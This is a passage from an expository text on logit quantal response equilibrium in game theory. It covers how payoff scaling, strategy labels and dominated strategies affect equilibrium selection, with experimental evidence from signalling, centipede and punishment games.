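Dividing player 2's payoffs by 4 has the same effect as dividing player 2's precision by 4, and it can change the selected equilibrium. This is a problem if payoffs represent utility, because in standard utility theory multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the preferences they represent. Saying that two players have the same λ is then meaningful only if we can compare their utilities. Bland and Turocy point out that λ is measured in units of inverse utility.

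With money payoffs, the unit is at least well defined. Friedman and Mauersberger also argue that players can differ as individuals without breaking the symmetry between roles. If an experimenter assigns people to roles at random, the average response should be the same in each role.

This is a good defence for experiments, but it doesn't apply when a large company faces a small one, or a professional faces a beginner. Even in experiments, a common precision can fail. Haile and colleagues cite a study in which McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that logit with a common λ did not fit behaviour in asymmetric matching pennies games, and so proposed a separate λ for each player.

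### Does precision rise smoothly?

Zhang reports that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment, which supports the idea that people make fewer errors as they learn. But the estimates differ considerably between experiments, and a rising λ does not mean that play follows the path all the way to the equilibrium.

One obstacle is a fold. To follow the path around it, players would have to become less precise as they gained experience.

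Another obstacle is that greater precision makes the logit-response dynamics unstable in some games, as Compte (2023) shows in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*. He calls the precision up to which they remain stable the barrier to learning. In three-player matching pennies, for example, players who learn in this way start to cycle once λ exceeds 4.

Compte responds by predicting the logit equilibrium at the barrier. This keeps the idea that people become more precise with experience, but it predicts a point on the path where some error remains, rather than the Nash equilibrium at the path's end.

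### Adding labels to Stag

The argument also assumes that inexperienced players choose uniformly among their strategies, so the result depends on how many strategies the modeller lists. Suppose that a hunter who chooses Stag then picks one of k labels, which do not affect any payoff and which the other hunter never sees.

Each hunter now has k plans that begin with Stag and one plan that chooses Hare. With noise over whole plans, let p be the total probability of Stag. If the other hunter also chooses Stag with probability p, each Stag plan has weight exp(4λp) and Hare has weight exp(3λ), so

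ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln k + λ(4p − 3)

At λ = 0, this gives p = k/(k + 1). Stag has the higher expected payoff only if p is above 3/4, so the number of labels determines which way the path goes.

| Labels k | Stag at λ = 0 | Payoff from Stag at λ = 0 | Stag at λ = 1 | End of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.059 | Hare |
| 2 | 0.667 | 2.67 | 0.158 | Hare |
| 3 | 0.750 | 3.00 | 0.750 | mixed equilibrium |
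| 4 | 0.800 | 3.20 | 0.862 | Stag |

With three labels, the path starts at the mixed equilibrium and stays there. This is a special case, because another curve of solutions crosses the path at λ = 4/3. A program that turns onto that curve can reach Stag or Hare instead of the mixed equilibrium.

The choice of label gives Stag an entropy bonus of τ ln k. The bonus vanishes as τ goes to zero, but by then the hunters may expect each other to choose Stag often enough to make it worthwhile without the bonus.

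With noise at each move, the labels have no effect, because the agent who chooses between Stag and Hare receives no bonus for the later choice of label. For every k, the path is the same as in the original stag hunt and ends at Hare.

However, this depends on how we draw the tree. If the hunter chooses directly from a list such as "Hare", "Stag with label 1" and "Stag with label 2", he makes only one move, so the agent path is the same as the path over plans. Anyone defending the agent version must therefore argue that the tree correctly describes which decisions people make separately.

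### Can we remove the effect of labels?

One solution is to start from a reference profile that gives Hare probability 1/2 and each of the k Stag plans probability 1/(2k). The ln k term then disappears, and the path is the same as without labels.

But the choice of reference then needs its own justification, because it can determine which equilibrium the path reaches. In the original stag hunt, any reference that gives Stag a probability above 3/4 leads to the Stag equilibrium. More generally, a path can reach any strict Nash equilibrium, where every player would lose by deviating, if its reference is close enough to that equilibrium. Nearby, the equilibrium actions are the best responses, so every logit response with λ > 0 gives them more probability than the reference does, and the path can't move away.

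A reference based on evidence, such as how people play a game the first time they see it, would add information to the prediction. Without such evidence, choosing the reference may just be an indirect way of choosing the equilibrium.

Another solution is an entropy measure that ignores copies. In the stag hunt, this would count all the Stag plans as one option, so randomising among labels would earn no bonus. Exact copies are easy to find because they always give the same payoffs, but near-copies are harder. If each label changed the payoff by a different tiny amount, no two plans would be identical, but the path would hardly change. A more general measure therefore has to give less credit for randomising between similar strategies, and the result then depends on how one measures similarity. In 2025, researchers used an entropy of this kind in a method for evaluating language models, so that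 adding redundant models or test prompts would not distort the ratings.

Neither kind of merging deals with bad strategies that are not copies. Zhang proves that in a symmetric two-player game, adding one suitably chosen strictly dominated strategy can make the path lead to any strict symmetric equilibrium. In his example, two players choose A or B:

| A player's payoff from | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
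|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C (added) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without C, the path leads both players to choose A. When C is added, the path leads both to choose B, even though C is always worse than B and a rational player would therefore never choose it.

Let a and c be the probabilities of A and C on the symmetric path. The payoff from C exceeds the payoff from A by 6c − 5a. If a and c were equal at some λ > 0, C would have the higher payoff, so a logit player would choose it more often than A, contradicting a = c. C becomes more likely than A as soon as λ rises above zero, and since the two probabilities can't be equal again, it stays more likely along the whole path. C is strictly dominated, so its probability goes to zero, and the probability of A, which is smaller, does too.

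This is a serious weakness in a theory of what rational players should do, but it may matter less in a theory of what people do. Zhang cites experiments by Cooper and others in which dominated strategies that could never be part of an equilibrium still influenced which equilibrium people reached.

### Evidence from signalling games

In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a message, and a receiver who sees only the message responds. Such games often have several sequential equilibria because the receiver can hold many beliefs after a message that no one was expected to send.

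The intuitive criterion is a common way to narrow these beliefs. It rules out equilibria that depend on the receiver attributing an unexpected message to a type of sender who could not gain from sending it. In agent logit equilibrium, beliefs instead depend on how often each type would send the message by mistake.

In their 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey applied the agent version to data from signalling experiments by Banks and colleagues and by Brandts and Holt. They report that the equilibrium selected by the path predicted patterns in the players' behaviour, even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion. This is direct evidence for the selection argument, because the games had several equilibria and the path selected one. But the evidence covers only a few small games and doesn't show that the same selection would work if labels or dominated strategies were added.

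### Evidence from the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey also reanalysed their 1992 experiment on the centipede game. Two players alternate moves. On each move, a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, leaving the other player the smaller one, or passes. The piles start at $0.40 and $0.10 and double after every pass. In the four-move version, if nobody takes, the first player gets $6.40 and the second gets $1.60. The six-move version has two more rounds of doubling, so these amounts rise to $25.60 and $6.40.

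In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes immediately. The player with the last move does better by taking, so the other player should take one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Few people took immediately in the experiment.

Agent logit equilibrium can explain why passing is attractive. At the estimated precision for the four-move game, λ = 1.70, the last player takes with probability 0.938. Passing at the third move is worth 0.938 × $0.80 + 0.062 × $6.40, or about $1.15, compared with $1.60 for taking, so the third mover takes with probability 0.683. Because either later move may still be a pass, passing at the second move is worth about $1.26, compared with $0.80 for taking.

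In an erratum to their 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) corrected the figures for a second model with an additional parameter. The reported probabilities match a version in which 4% of players in the shorter game and 3% in the longer one always pass. The next table compares both models with the data.

| Game and move | Times reached | Share who took | Agent logit | With some who always pass |
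|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, 1st | 281 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.085 |
| 2nd | 261 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| 3rd | 161 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.779 |
| 4th | 57 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Six moves, 1st | 281 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.029 |
| 2nd | 279 | 0.065 | 0.252 | 0.057 |
| 3rd | 261 | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| 4th | 205 | 0.527 | 0.478 | 0.535 |
| 5th | 97 | 0.73 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| 6th | 26 | 0.846 | 0.980 | 0.931 |

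(The erratum gives 0.527 for the fifth move of the longer game, apparently by mistake. Play reached the fifth move 97 times and the sixth 26 times, so 71 of the 97 players took, which is 0.73.)

Agent logit correctly predicts that players take more often towards the end. It also fits much better than Nash equilibrium with uniform errors, which fits no better here than random choice. But agent logit predicts that about a quarter of players take at the first move, whereas only 7% did so in the shorter game and fewer than 1% in the longer one.

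Allowing for players who always pass raises the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, from −424.9 to −402.5 in the shorter game and from −534.0 to −454.4 in the longer one. These are large gains for one extra parameter, although the same people played several times, so their choices are not fully independent. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) concluded that agent logit could account for behaviour previously explained by altruism. The corrected figures suggest that errors explain much of the passing but not all of it.

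The estimates are also evidence against a fixed precision. With payoffs in dollars, λ is 1.70 in the four-move game (bounds 1.54 and 1.87) and 0.61 in the six-move game (bounds 0.55 and 0.64). An estimate from one game would therefore give poor predictions for the other, even though the rules are almost identical.

The data are also far from the end of the path. As λ goes to infinity, agent logit predicts that the first player takes immediately, which almost nobody did. The experiment therefore supports logit equilibrium with moderate precision as a rough description of behaviour, but not the limiting logit equilibrium as a prediction.

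### Evidence from games with punishment

Zhang applies the path to a game in which one player can pay to help another, who can then pay to fine the first for refusing. If helping and punishing cost the same, the path over plans leads to helping when the fine is more than about four times the cost of imposing it. At the end of that path, the second player would punish a refusal with probability 1/2.

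He compares this with experiments in which groups contribute to a shared fund and can punish those who don't. Sefton and colleagues found no effect on contributions when each unit spent on punishment cost the target one unit, while Fehr and Gächter found a large increase when each unit cost the target three. The path over plans is consistent with the general pattern that stronger punishment encourages cooperation.

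But the agent version has a different limit. The game has the structure of the entry game, with punishment in place of fighting, so at the end of the agent path nobody punishes or helps, however large the fine. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people decided whether to punish after seeing what others had contributed, and this timing fits the agent version better. Their willingness to pay to punish is therefore hard to explain as a rare mistake, and may instead reflect a desire to punish that the money payoffs leave out.
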